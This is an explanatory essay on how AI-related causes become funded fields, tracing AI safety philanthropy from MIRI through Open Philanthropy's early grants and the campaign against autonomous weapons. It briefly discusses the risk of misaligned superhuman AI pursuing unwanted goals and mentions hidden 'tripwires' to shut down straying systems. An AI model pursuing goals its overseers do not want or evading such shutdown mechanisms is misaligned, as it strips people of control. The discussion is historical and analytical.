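# How AI-related causes move from fringe concern to funded field

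## What counts as a fringe concern and a funded one

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from faulty or misused systems or from the loss of human control over very capable ones. In the early 2000s a few philosophers and programmers worked on it, and almost nobody earned a living from it. In 2025 its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gave about $409 million. That figure comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders by the grant-making platform Manifund.

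The separate worries within AI safety have very uneven histories. They include the worries that armies will leave the decision to kill to machines, that nobody understands how neural networks reach their outputs, that AI systems might themselves suffer, and that a small group could use AI to seize power. Some of these went from a handful of unpaid advocates to a profession in about a decade. Others had serious arguments and a few loyal readers but never attracted funding. Comparing them requires fixed terms, because people in this area use "cause" and "field" loosely.

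### Fringe concern, funded cause, field

A fringe concern is one that a few people argue for, with almost no paid work behind it. A funded cause is a concern to which funders of any kind have committed at least $10 million in total. A field exists once several independent organisations employ people to work on one problem, and those people share venues and a literature. A concern with half a dozen salaried people and $2 million behind it falls between a fringe concern and a funded cause.

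Money doesn't guarantee a field either. The large grants that Coefficient Giving named in September 2026 included $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If a single grant of that size went to the only organisation working on a concern, the concern would meet the funding threshold but still have no field.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats a field as any recognizably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject, whoever pays them, so a circle of unpaid enthusiasts could qualify. It argues that the boundary matters outside universities because it affects whom the public and politicians treat as experts, and that this effect grows once journals, funding bodies and academic departments are organised around it. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation*, a forum essay, uses "field" and "cause" interchangeably,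 then asks which organisations help each one with donations, careers and coordination. It names none for biosecurity in any of those categories. Requiring a field to have several independent employers is stricter, but has one practical advantage. A community that depends on one funder can disappear when the funder does. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI work, was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The fund disappeared too, and some of its grantees had to give money back.

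Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is hard to classify in these terms. A dataset published on the forum LessWrong in 2026 lists only about $1 million in grants earmarked for it, a tenth of the bar for a funded cause, against 657 papers in 2025 alone. Yet interpretability is not fringe. Companies, universities and nonprofits all employ people to work on it, and it comfortably meets the definition of a field. It is also a funded cause if other money counts, since one startup, Goodfire, raised $50 million from investors to work on it. The $1 million is surely too low even for grants, because donors who support a training programme or a whole research group may pay for interpretability without naming it in the grant's title. A small grant total is therefore weak evidence that a concern lacks money, though it is better evidence when no company has a reason to hire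 people to work on that concern.

### The $10 million bar

The $10 million bar comes from *Wild animal welfare?* (Wagner, 2024). Wagner used it in a 2023 set of prediction markets on which new causes would attract substantial funding. He reasoned that at that level, work on a cause has moved beyond exploratory research, and people are building organisations and attempting real interventions. He later conceded that the bar was fairly easy for some causes to meet, and considered also asking about $50 million or $100 million.

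His rule was narrower than the definition above. *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*, the text of a companion market, limits the count to money from funders close to effective altruism between October 2023 and the start of 2030. A gift from the Gates Foundation or Elon Musk would not have counted. That restriction does more harm than good in a historical comparison, since governments and companies paid for several of the concerns that grew fastest. Counting every source since the beginning is fairer, though it also makes it easier for a concern to qualify as funded.

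Company payrolls are the largest source of funding that is hard to measure against the $10 million bar. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving mildly complains that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. Ten such people earning $1 million each would reach the bar in a single year, but no grant database would show the spending. For concerns that developed inside companies, the date of passing $10 million is therefore usually an estimate with a wide margin of error, and the date of the first announced team is more certain.

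The definition covers committed money, so pledges count, but payment can come years later. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported the amount donors had agreed to give for 2025, which was over $30 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund notes that the foundation still had not published a list of them by 1 November. The clearest evidence is an itemized grant, meaning a published one with a named recipient, a sum and a year. For example, the *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22,732,096 in October 2026, along with smaller grants for named projects.

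Those two Epoch grants point to another weakness of the $10 million threshold, which stays fixed while funding grows. In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to technical AI safety, so $10 million was more than eight years of giving at that rate. Ten years later it was spending $10 million on AI roughly every nine days. Crossing the threshold was therefore rarer in 2017 than in 2026, and the date a concern crossed it is more informative than the fact that it did.

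### Who pays

Philanthropists were the first funders, and their money remains the easiest to trace. Coefficient Giving draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it gave more than twice as much to AI safety as the combined total of the other funders for which Manifund gives figures. These include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors ($60 million); the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn ($35 million); and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic ($30 million). Giving is expected to grow in 2026. Manifund estimates about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, though that covers all its funding for catastrophic risks, and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, up from nothing. Because giving is so concentrated, a few staff members at one funder can determine whether a concern gets funded at all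 if they change their minds.

Governments began funding the field on a large scale in 2023, mostly through national AI safety institutes and research agencies. They tend to announce multi-year programme budgets, which look much larger than grants and are hard to compare with them. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, contribute mainly through salaries and computing power. Venture investors buy shares in startups that sell safety or security products. Their investment shows that they expect customers, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone took the concern seriously, so a concern that counts as funded only because of venture money should be labelled that way.

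Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It comes up repeatedly in these cases because its donors, career advisers and forum members were looking for large problems that others neglected. Fringe concerns about AI fit that description years before most institutions would consider them.

### Six candidate causes

People explaining how a concern went from fringe to funded usually credit one of six things. Each leaves evidence that an outsider can look for and date, but that evidence can mislead.

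| Tipping factor | Observable sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark text | Funders, founders or officials name a particular book or paper as their reason for acting | People cite the famous text afterwards, whatever moved them at the time |
| Dedicated organisation | A registered body or named programme with salaried staff and the concern as its main work | A website and two volunteers can look like an organisation |
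| Champion at a large funder | A staff member's published case for the concern, then first grants from that person's budget | Outsiders seldom see the internal argument, and those who lose it seldom publish |
| Hiring by a frontier lab | A job advertisement, team page or announcement that names the concern | A company can relabel staff it already has |
| Career-advice listing | The first appearance of the concern on the problem list or job board of an adviser such as 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit close to effective altruism | The adviser may list a concern because the money has already come |
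| Triggering event | An outside event with a public date, such as a product launch or an accident, that later grants, budgets or laws cite | Something newsworthy happens every month, and one can always find an event near the turning point |

The champion is the hardest of the six to observe and possibly the most important, given how few large funders there are. The clearest description of one at work comes from outside AI. In Coefficient Giving's letter, chief executive Alexander Berger recalls making some small first grants to groups campaigning for more housing when he was the programme officer for American policy. Those grants were enough to make his employer the biggest funder of a movement that academics had long agreed with but hardly anyone had organised. The change came when a person with a budget acted on an economic argument that had existed for years.

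The factors also cause one another. A landmark text may persuade a champion, the champion's grant can create a dedicated organisation, and a career adviser can then list that organisation's vacancies. The order in which the factors appeared, and especially whether each came before or after the money, is therefore more informative than how many of the six a concern had.

A study of how concerns become funded causes has to include the ones that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten concerns became funded causes and all ten had a landmark text. If forty other concerns stalled, and thirty-six of those also had a landmark text, then 22% of the concerns with such a text succeeded (ten of forty-six), against 20% of all concerns, so having the text predicts almost nothing. Studying only the successes, which statisticians call selection on the outcome, hides the thirty-six. Funders' own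 histories tend to have this bias. Coefficient Giving describes in a letter how it gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now a training programme with several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars. It also admits that many of its most important grantees did not look promising at the start. The letter doesn't include a count of similar grants that led nowhere, and without one nobody can say how good a bet the first $250,000 was.

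### The LessWrong dataset

The 2026 LessWrong dataset is the most convenient source for dates and sums across many concerns. It lists 323 documented events from 2005 to the middle of 2026, sorted among 129 actors and 18 research directions. Each row gives a year, an actor, a type of event (such as a founding, a publication or a grant), a source and the author's confidence in it. The dataset also includes yearly counts of papers and a table of 79 itemized grants totaling $763.6 million. To avoid double counting, it uses separate tables for donors' annual totals, $268.5 million of venture investment, and pledges or budgets with no matching grant. This sound precaution explains why one funder can have two totals. Open Philanthropy, for example, has $176.8 million in itemized grants and about $304.5 million in annual totals.

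The collection is one person's work, though, and its coverage is sparse in some important places. The author searched recent years far more closely than early ones and acknowledges that this partly explains why so many events fall in 2024. The author also describes the explanations of why directions rose or fell as interpretations of the events.

The dataset's money table is only partly itemized. It has 79 entries, fewer than the 88 grants Manifund counts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 alone. The table records the fund's $144 million as six yearly totals, some of which disagree with other accounts. It gives $42.3 million for 2023 and $24.0 million for 2024, while Manifund, using the fund's own chart, gives $33 million and $41 million. The table also counts pledged government money, listing the British, Canadian and Australian institutes and a programme at ARIA, a British research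 agency, largely at their stated budgets, some of which cover four or five years. At the dataset's own exchange rates, those budgets come to about $255 million, a third of the grand total, and much of that money may not yet have been paid out.

The LessWrong dataset misses even more of recent philanthropy. It has about $335 million in grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025 by Manifund's count. For 2024, it includes about $28 million of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, drawn from the funder's public grants database, while Coefficient Giving itself reports $46 million, rising to $157 million in 2025. The public database is also incomplete. Manifund could not find a $160 million grant made in July 2026 to an organisation named Resolution there. Manifund has since built a much larger database, Trace, with $2.8 billion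 in over 4,500 grants, but warns that AI did most of the tagging by cause and that totals for funders that do not report their donations are best guesses. Trace is the better guide to the size of recent funding, while the LessWrong dataset is more useful for the order of events and the years between them.

Its measure of attention is cruder than its measure of money. The author counted preprints whose titles or abstracts contain certain phrases, and the count depends heavily on which phrases are used. Removing the word "interpretability" from one search cut the count severalfold, because the word had also matched general machine learning papers. Older work can also look new if its label is recent. The more reliable series counts each safety paper once across the whole field, and it rises from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging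 Technology Observatory, used a different method and found that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but was still only about 2% of all AI research. Its count omits articles published only in Chinese and anything not public.

The $763.6 million total excludes in-house spending by the frontier labs, because the companies do not publish it by topic. For example, it leaves out OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, because the promise had no dollar figure.

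## AI safety becomes a large funder's priority, 2000 to 2017

The central worry of AI safety is that people will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that these systems will be misaligned, meaning they will pursue goals people don't want. The shift from concern to funded cause is unusually well documented. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later steered a large funder into the area, published a long criticism of the main organisation working on the problem. In 2016 he published a long explanation of why he had changed his mind.

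### The Singularity Institute and its circle

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces concern about AI safety to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Nobody founded an organisation to work on the problem for the next 35 years.

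Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. The name referred to the idea that AI progress might at some point accelerate sharply. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The founders initially wanted to build the technology themselves. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, their tax filings until 2007 gave their purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

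Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the Institute's turn from building AI to countering its risks to 2005, after staff realised that a superintelligence could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. The two dates are compatible, since a tax form can lag behind a change of plan. But the change was more gradual than either date suggests. Yudkowsky had already published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, about keeping a self-improving system's goals in line with human interests. Karnofsky, who met the group in 2007, recalled that its staff still thought they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

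Very little money was involved. The Institute began accepting donations in April 2001. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, a major event in its finances. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Timelines Wiki gives its founding year as 2005, and Campos and Schiff give 2003. The 2003 date looks like a slip, because Campos and Schiff's chapter also dates Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to 2013 while citing the 2014 edition.

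The Institute's contacts mattered more than its budget. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. So a group of people worried about general AI helped finance one of the first companies that set out to build it, years before any large funder paid for work on the risks.

### A sceptic with a budget

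In 2007, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results. Karnofsky met Institute supporters that year and found their ideas fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute, and he took this as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments he hadn't heard.

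In June 2010, he wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010) that the risks and upsides of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't think giving to the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff that February, the list of activities included a plan for a panel of recognised experts to sort out the academic literature on subjects such as nutrition. A few months later he debated the Institute's value with one of its donors, Jaan Tallinn. In the exchange, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it strayed from expected behaviour. He conceded that the value of such tools was hard to assess because nobody knew when the systems that needed them would arrive.

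In May 2012 Karnofsky posted his case against the Institute on LessWrong, where its supporters would read it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) raised two main objections to the Institute's theory.

The first concerned the plan to build an AI with provably "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute wrote a formal proof that the system was safe and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it before switching the system on. The proof could contain an error, its definition of safety could be wrong, or the system could have good goals but a false picture of the world. Cryptographers still find such mistakes in their own security proofs after decades of practice. Complex plans usually fail without trial and error, and the first trial of this one would be the actual launch.

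His second objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some measurable aim, given the available data. A tool then shows a person the answer, while an agent acts on it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, as they can in most software, they can build very capable AI that only gives advice. Such a tool could even help people solve the problem of Friendly goals. Karnofsky answered the argument that someone would build agents anyway to gain power quickly by saying that a programmer that reckless wouldn't bother with Friendliness theory either.

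He also thought the Institute was badly run and that withholding money from it would probably help its mission more than donating. But he described reducing risks to humanity's survival as a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said he would investigate it further.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, largely agreed with Karnofsky about its past competence. In the comments he described consolidated bank accounts and other recent reforms, and said the advisers he phoned when he took over told him nobody from the Institute had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky didn't accept the tool argument. He replied that getting the mathematics right is barely easier for a powerful "tool" than for an agent, and that errors in either would have much the same result. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post added a practical objection. Whenever one of his programs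 answered questions reliably, he gave it the power to act on the answers, to save himself the work. This objection is harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky's, because it applies even if safe tools are possible, so long as people go on to give them the power to act.

### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) says his views began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that researchers in the field mostly took no interest in the Institute's subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and that they rarely had concrete reasons for thinking the risks unreal. In January 2014 his team, which soon became Open Philanthropy, began a short investigation. By June he guessed that researchers were neglecting a real problem, and he hoped to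 make it a priority.

Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the landmark text of this case, about machines that greatly exceed human abilities in nearly every domain and the difficulty of giving them acceptable goals. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made nearly the same argument the Institute had been making without much success, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving machines goals that match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky saw didn't persuade him. No AI researcher he came across used anything like his own distinction between tools and agents, and friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

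So the book influenced him mainly through its reception. He had taken experts' silence as evidence that they had good answers, but when the book gave them a reason to speak, they offered none. But someone who thinks a book's subject is absurd may never write a rebuttal, so a lack of strong criticism can also mean that the strongest critics chose to spend their time on other things.

Karnofsky's team paused its investigation to wait for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, organized it with MIRI. Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hassabis and Elon Musk all attended, so mainstream researchers and company founders met people whom many of their colleagues had dismissed. An open letter on making AI robust and beneficial followed. The letter was worded too broadly for Karnofsky to take it as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*.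 He had once assumed that strong hidden counterarguments to the case for AI risk existed, but reports from the meeting convinced him that they did not. However, a conference on AI risk draws researchers who already think the topic deserves attention, so the attendees were less likely to raise such counterarguments.

Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers, and in the first half of 2015 the institute invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million. His pledge brought the money committed to AI safety past $10 million. Counting earlier donations to MIRI and Oxford might show that the total passed this mark slightly earlier, but nobody has published a complete total for them. Open Philanthropy had not yet made any grants in the area.

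Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant that August, adding $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's programme. A panel of technical experts chose which proposals received the money, and Karnofsky later wrote that his team would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had been choosing. The panel included Dario Amodei, a young AI researcher and a friend of Karnofsky's, and Open Philanthropy judged that his presence had probably helped.

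### Arguments, progress and trusted people

Musk's money also gave Karnofsky a reason not to fund AI safety, since the problem might no longer be neglected if others had noticed it when he did. He hired Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the field, and concluded that it was still short of people and money. By May 2016 Musk had moved much of his attention and funding to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size.

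That month Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, mainly in senior staff time, since few projects were ready for money. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance within 20 years of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had several kinds of reasons for changing his mind and gave them very different weights.

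| What changed | Kind of reason | Effect on his view |
|---|---|---|
| Experts had no strong reply to *Superintelligence*, and some agreed with it | Argument, judged by how experts reacted | Removed his main objection; the most important factor by his own account |
| No AI researcher used his tool-agent distinction | Argument, judged the same way | He stopped thinking it explained their lack of interest |
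| Deep learning and reinforcement learning advanced quickly | AI progress | Agents now looked easier to build than tools, and transparent systems looked harder to build |
| Advisers thought transformative AI possible within 20 years | AI progress, as trusted people interpreted it | Moved AI from one focus area among several to a top priority |
| He came to respect effective altruists and their reasoning | Trusted people | He gave more weight to arguments that came from them |
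| MIRI became better run | Evidence about one organisation | Weakened an objection to MIRI, though not to the wider concern |

The table omits the basic argument for worrying about misaligned AI because he had accepted the argument's logic since 2007. Hearing it made clearly for several years had not persuaded him to fund anything. In 2014, he changed his estimate of whether anyone could refute it.

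In the main image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. These results didn't show when transformative AI might arrive, so Karnofsky based his probability estimate on long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three junior researchers whom he called close friends. They and three other early-career researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that machines still couldn't reproduce, and considered whether a few advances might close the gap. Their combined guesses put the probability at 10% or more. A survey of leading AI researchers also supported this estimate, but Karnofsky gave it little weight because he suspected that they had answered without much thought.

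He acknowledged that the friends were not a representative sample, and he didn't expect an account built on undocumented conversations to convince outsiders. His own history is easier to check, because the posts of 2010 and 2012 and his note of June 2014 predate his change of mind and fit the story he told afterwards. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) also says that his move from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in the funder's decision. Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give individual leaders that kind of influence.

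### What one grant does to a series

Open Philanthropy's spending on the area, counted by the year it awarded each grant, then rose very fast. A single grant dominated the total in each of the first three years.

| Year | Total awarded | Largest grant | Largest grant's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | $1.19 million, Future of Life Institute | 100% | Nothing |
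| 2016 | $6.56 million | About $5.5 million, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | 84% | About $1.1 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | $30 million, OpenAI | 69% | $13.2 million |

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a press article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in October 2016, gave a running total of around $7.5 million, which is consistent with the first two rows.

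On these figures, giving grew 6.6-fold between 2016 and 2017. However, OpenAI was to receive its $30 million in instalments of $10 million a year. Spreading the grant over three years lowers the 2017 total to $23.2 million and the growth to about 3.5-fold, and adds $10 million to each of the 2018 and 2019 totals. Growth was steep even without the OpenAI grant. Excluding the largest grant from each year, giving rose twelvefold, from $1.1 million in 2016 to $13.2 million in 2017.

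Uneven giving like this is also hard to forecast. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of the funder's public database, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals. The line rose by $9 million a year, explained 40% of the variation, and projected $105 million for 2025. The funder gave about four times that amount to AI safety that year. A line fitted to the size of individual grants explained 0.4% of the variation, so there was essentially no trend to extend.

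It is debatable whether the OpenAI money should count as safety funding. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the donor foundation's record of the grant, describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art in AI. The $30 million was for general support. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

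Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI hardly needed the money, and its backers had already committed $1 billion. In his view, the real benefit to OpenAI was the approval of a respected safety funder. The case for the grant rests on early influence over a leading laboratory, which is very difficult to measure from outside. A cautious series would therefore give two totals for 2017, $43.2 million with the grant and $13.2 million without it.

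MIRI had kept the concern alive for fifteen years, but it gained much less from the change. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and then $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The second grant was an eighth of the sum that went to OpenAI. MIRI later gave up most of its technical research.

### Would deep learning have brought the money anyway?

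A simpler explanation than the influence of individual champions is that systems based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, improved so quickly after 2012 that someone was bound to worry about where they were heading and pay for research. On this view, Karnofsky merely happened to be advising a wealthy donor at the time.

Karnofsky had no part in Musk's gift, which was enough by itself to make AI safety a funded cause. Karnofsky wrote that without a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI safety would probably still have been a focus area but would not have ranked so high. AI progress therefore affected how much Open Philanthropy did. It probably also helped *Superintelligence*, because readers in 2014 had reasons to take the subject seriously that readers of Yudkowsky's papers in 2005 lacked.

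Progress in AI raised the priority of a concern that Karnofsky had already accepted for other reasons. His investigation began in January 2014, and by early 2015 he believed the risk was real. His views on how soon transformative AI might arrive shifted mostly during 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Others with money saw the same progress and drew different conclusions. Google bought DeepMind for $500 million, the AI company Vicarious reportedly raised $72 million, and OpenAI's founders secured their $1 billion. Almost all of this money paid for making AI more capable. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some private labs were informally interested in the risks and that little technical work was dedicated to them. The labs began hiring for safety at about the same time as his programme began. In June 2016 his three advisers and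 others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out the problem in terms that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. By March 2017 Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI.

Without Karnofsky, Musk and later companies would very likely still have provided some money, but it's much less clear that anyone would have paid for steady work outside the companies. Musk's programme was due to last three years, his attention had moved elsewhere after one, and governments did not spend heavily until after 2022. Karnofsky's early grants went to a new university centre and an existing nonprofit as well as to a laboratory. This mattered because a field, unlike a cause that merely has funding, has several independent employers. This judgement rests on one case and can't be tested.

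### One funder and one community

Critics have focused on a drawback of relying on one champion. Campos and Schiff repeat the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they attribute partly to the influence of the rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong. They also report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research, so some of their ideas might not apply to real systems. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims.

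Some of the criticism came from within the field. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who considered AI among the best causes to work on, thought that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the level of investment they attracted, which was tens of millions of dollars. In the institute's summary of an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he notes that there was very little writing on existential accidents beyond Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays.

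Karnofsky's own account shows how the narrowing can happen. He came to respect effective altruists more partly because they had seen AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he had come to respect them. He also thought his social circle, which included his housemate Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, had influenced him slightly. Each step may have been reasonable, but the two beliefs were no longer independent evidence for each other.

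He replied that the subject had no established field of experts. Computer scientists had little professional reason to study risks from systems nobody had built, so the people who had thought longest about those risks were bound to come from a small circle. In 2016 he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. To guard against this, his team asked 35 researchers outside its network for conversations, seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most had spent little time on the question and seemed generally supportive, and the team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected.

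The largest grants of 2016 and 2017 went to Russell's centre and to OpenAI, whose researchers had conventional standing in AI. This is evidence against the idea that the funder only paid its friends, though it is weaker for OpenAI because some of its researchers lived in Karnofsky's house. A few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky's team suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so its survey of critics probably missed some of the most important ones.

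## Autonomous weapons and the decision of Human Rights Watch

The decisive change of mind on autonomous weapons came at Human Rights Watch, an organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments to end them, whereas on AI safety it came at a large funder. Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had followed the issue since 2007, years before anyone knew how it would turn out, so her evidence is less exposed to selection on the outcome than most histories of successful causes.

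An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone activates it, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description, and that person may not know what it will hit, or when or where. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), many military drones fall outside this definition because a remote operator makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

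### Warnings without takers

In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter dates the first warnings about autonomous weapons to 2004 and credits them to the group that later called itself the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its best-known member was Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University who had no experience of advocacy. In 2007 he began calling on states to negotiate a global code of conduct for these weapons. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the committee, the first organisation dedicated to the problem.

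*‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) gives a detailed chronology of what followed, based partly on interviews with campaigners. The academics first approached powerful disarmament organisations, but Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, both declined, dismissing the subject as "too science-fiction". In March 2008 Richard Moyes, an experienced campaigner against cluster bombs, said he was interested in a ban, but his own organisation gave him little support. In spring 2011 no non-governmental organisation had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

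### The report and the campaign

Autonomous weapons appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch in October 2011. Mary Wareham, who worked on weapons there and later coordinated the campaign, recalled that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year without urgency. Meanwhile Moyes had left his employer and co-founded a small organisation, Article 36, which in March 2012 became the first such group to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch began its own report soon afterwards and published it on 19 November.

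*Losing Humanity*, a landmark Human Rights Watch report, cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. It argued that such weapons could never meet the standards of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war by requiring attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Human Rights Watch thought that only a person could make these judgements. The report's executive summary classified weapons by how much control a person keeps over them. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if an operator could override it in theory but supervised it too loosely for the override to matter.

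Other organisations joined quickly. According to Carpenter, nine well-known groups joined a steering committee within a month of the report. Thirty groups attended a conference in London in April 2013, just before the public launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 29 had signed up by mid-May. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) puts the membership at 51 a year later. States also moved quickly, first discussing the weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013 and then, in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons states regard as excessively harmful or indiscriminate.

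The coalition was older than the report, however. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that seven groups agreed to form it at a meeting in New York on 17 November 2012, two days before the report was published. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) dates its founding to October. Either way, the first partners joined before the public had read the report, so its reception can't have persuaded them, as the reception of *Superintelligence* persuaded Karnofsky. Human Rights Watch's decision to commit its staff is a better explanation, though the report may have persuaded those who joined later.

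### Carpenter's gatekeeper theory

Since the early 1990s, campaigners have won bans on several weapons. Carpenter (2011) observes in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* that they overlooked at least as many comparable weapons, and she proposes a three-step theory to explain the difference.

People who care about a problem define it and propose it to organisations with more reach. Scholars call these people issue entrepreneurs. Staff at the best-connected organisations, the gatekeepers, then vet the proposal, considering the problem itself and how it would fit their existing work and relations with allies. If one gatekeeper adopts the issue, other organisations take this as a sign that it is legitimate and worth their time, and join. If the gatekeepers decline, smaller groups mostly leave the issue alone, however serious it is. Carpenter identifies two main gatekeepers in humanitarian disarmament,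 Human Rights Watch and the ICRC.

For *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), Carpenter ran focus groups with humanitarian workers about a neglected problem, the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape. She coded the discussions for the explanations of issue adoption that other scholars had proposed. She concluded that adoption depends mainly on relations between networks of organisations that work on different subjects, and less on what happens within any one network. Organisations may therefore neglect a problem that falls between human rights, children's welfare and sexual violence.

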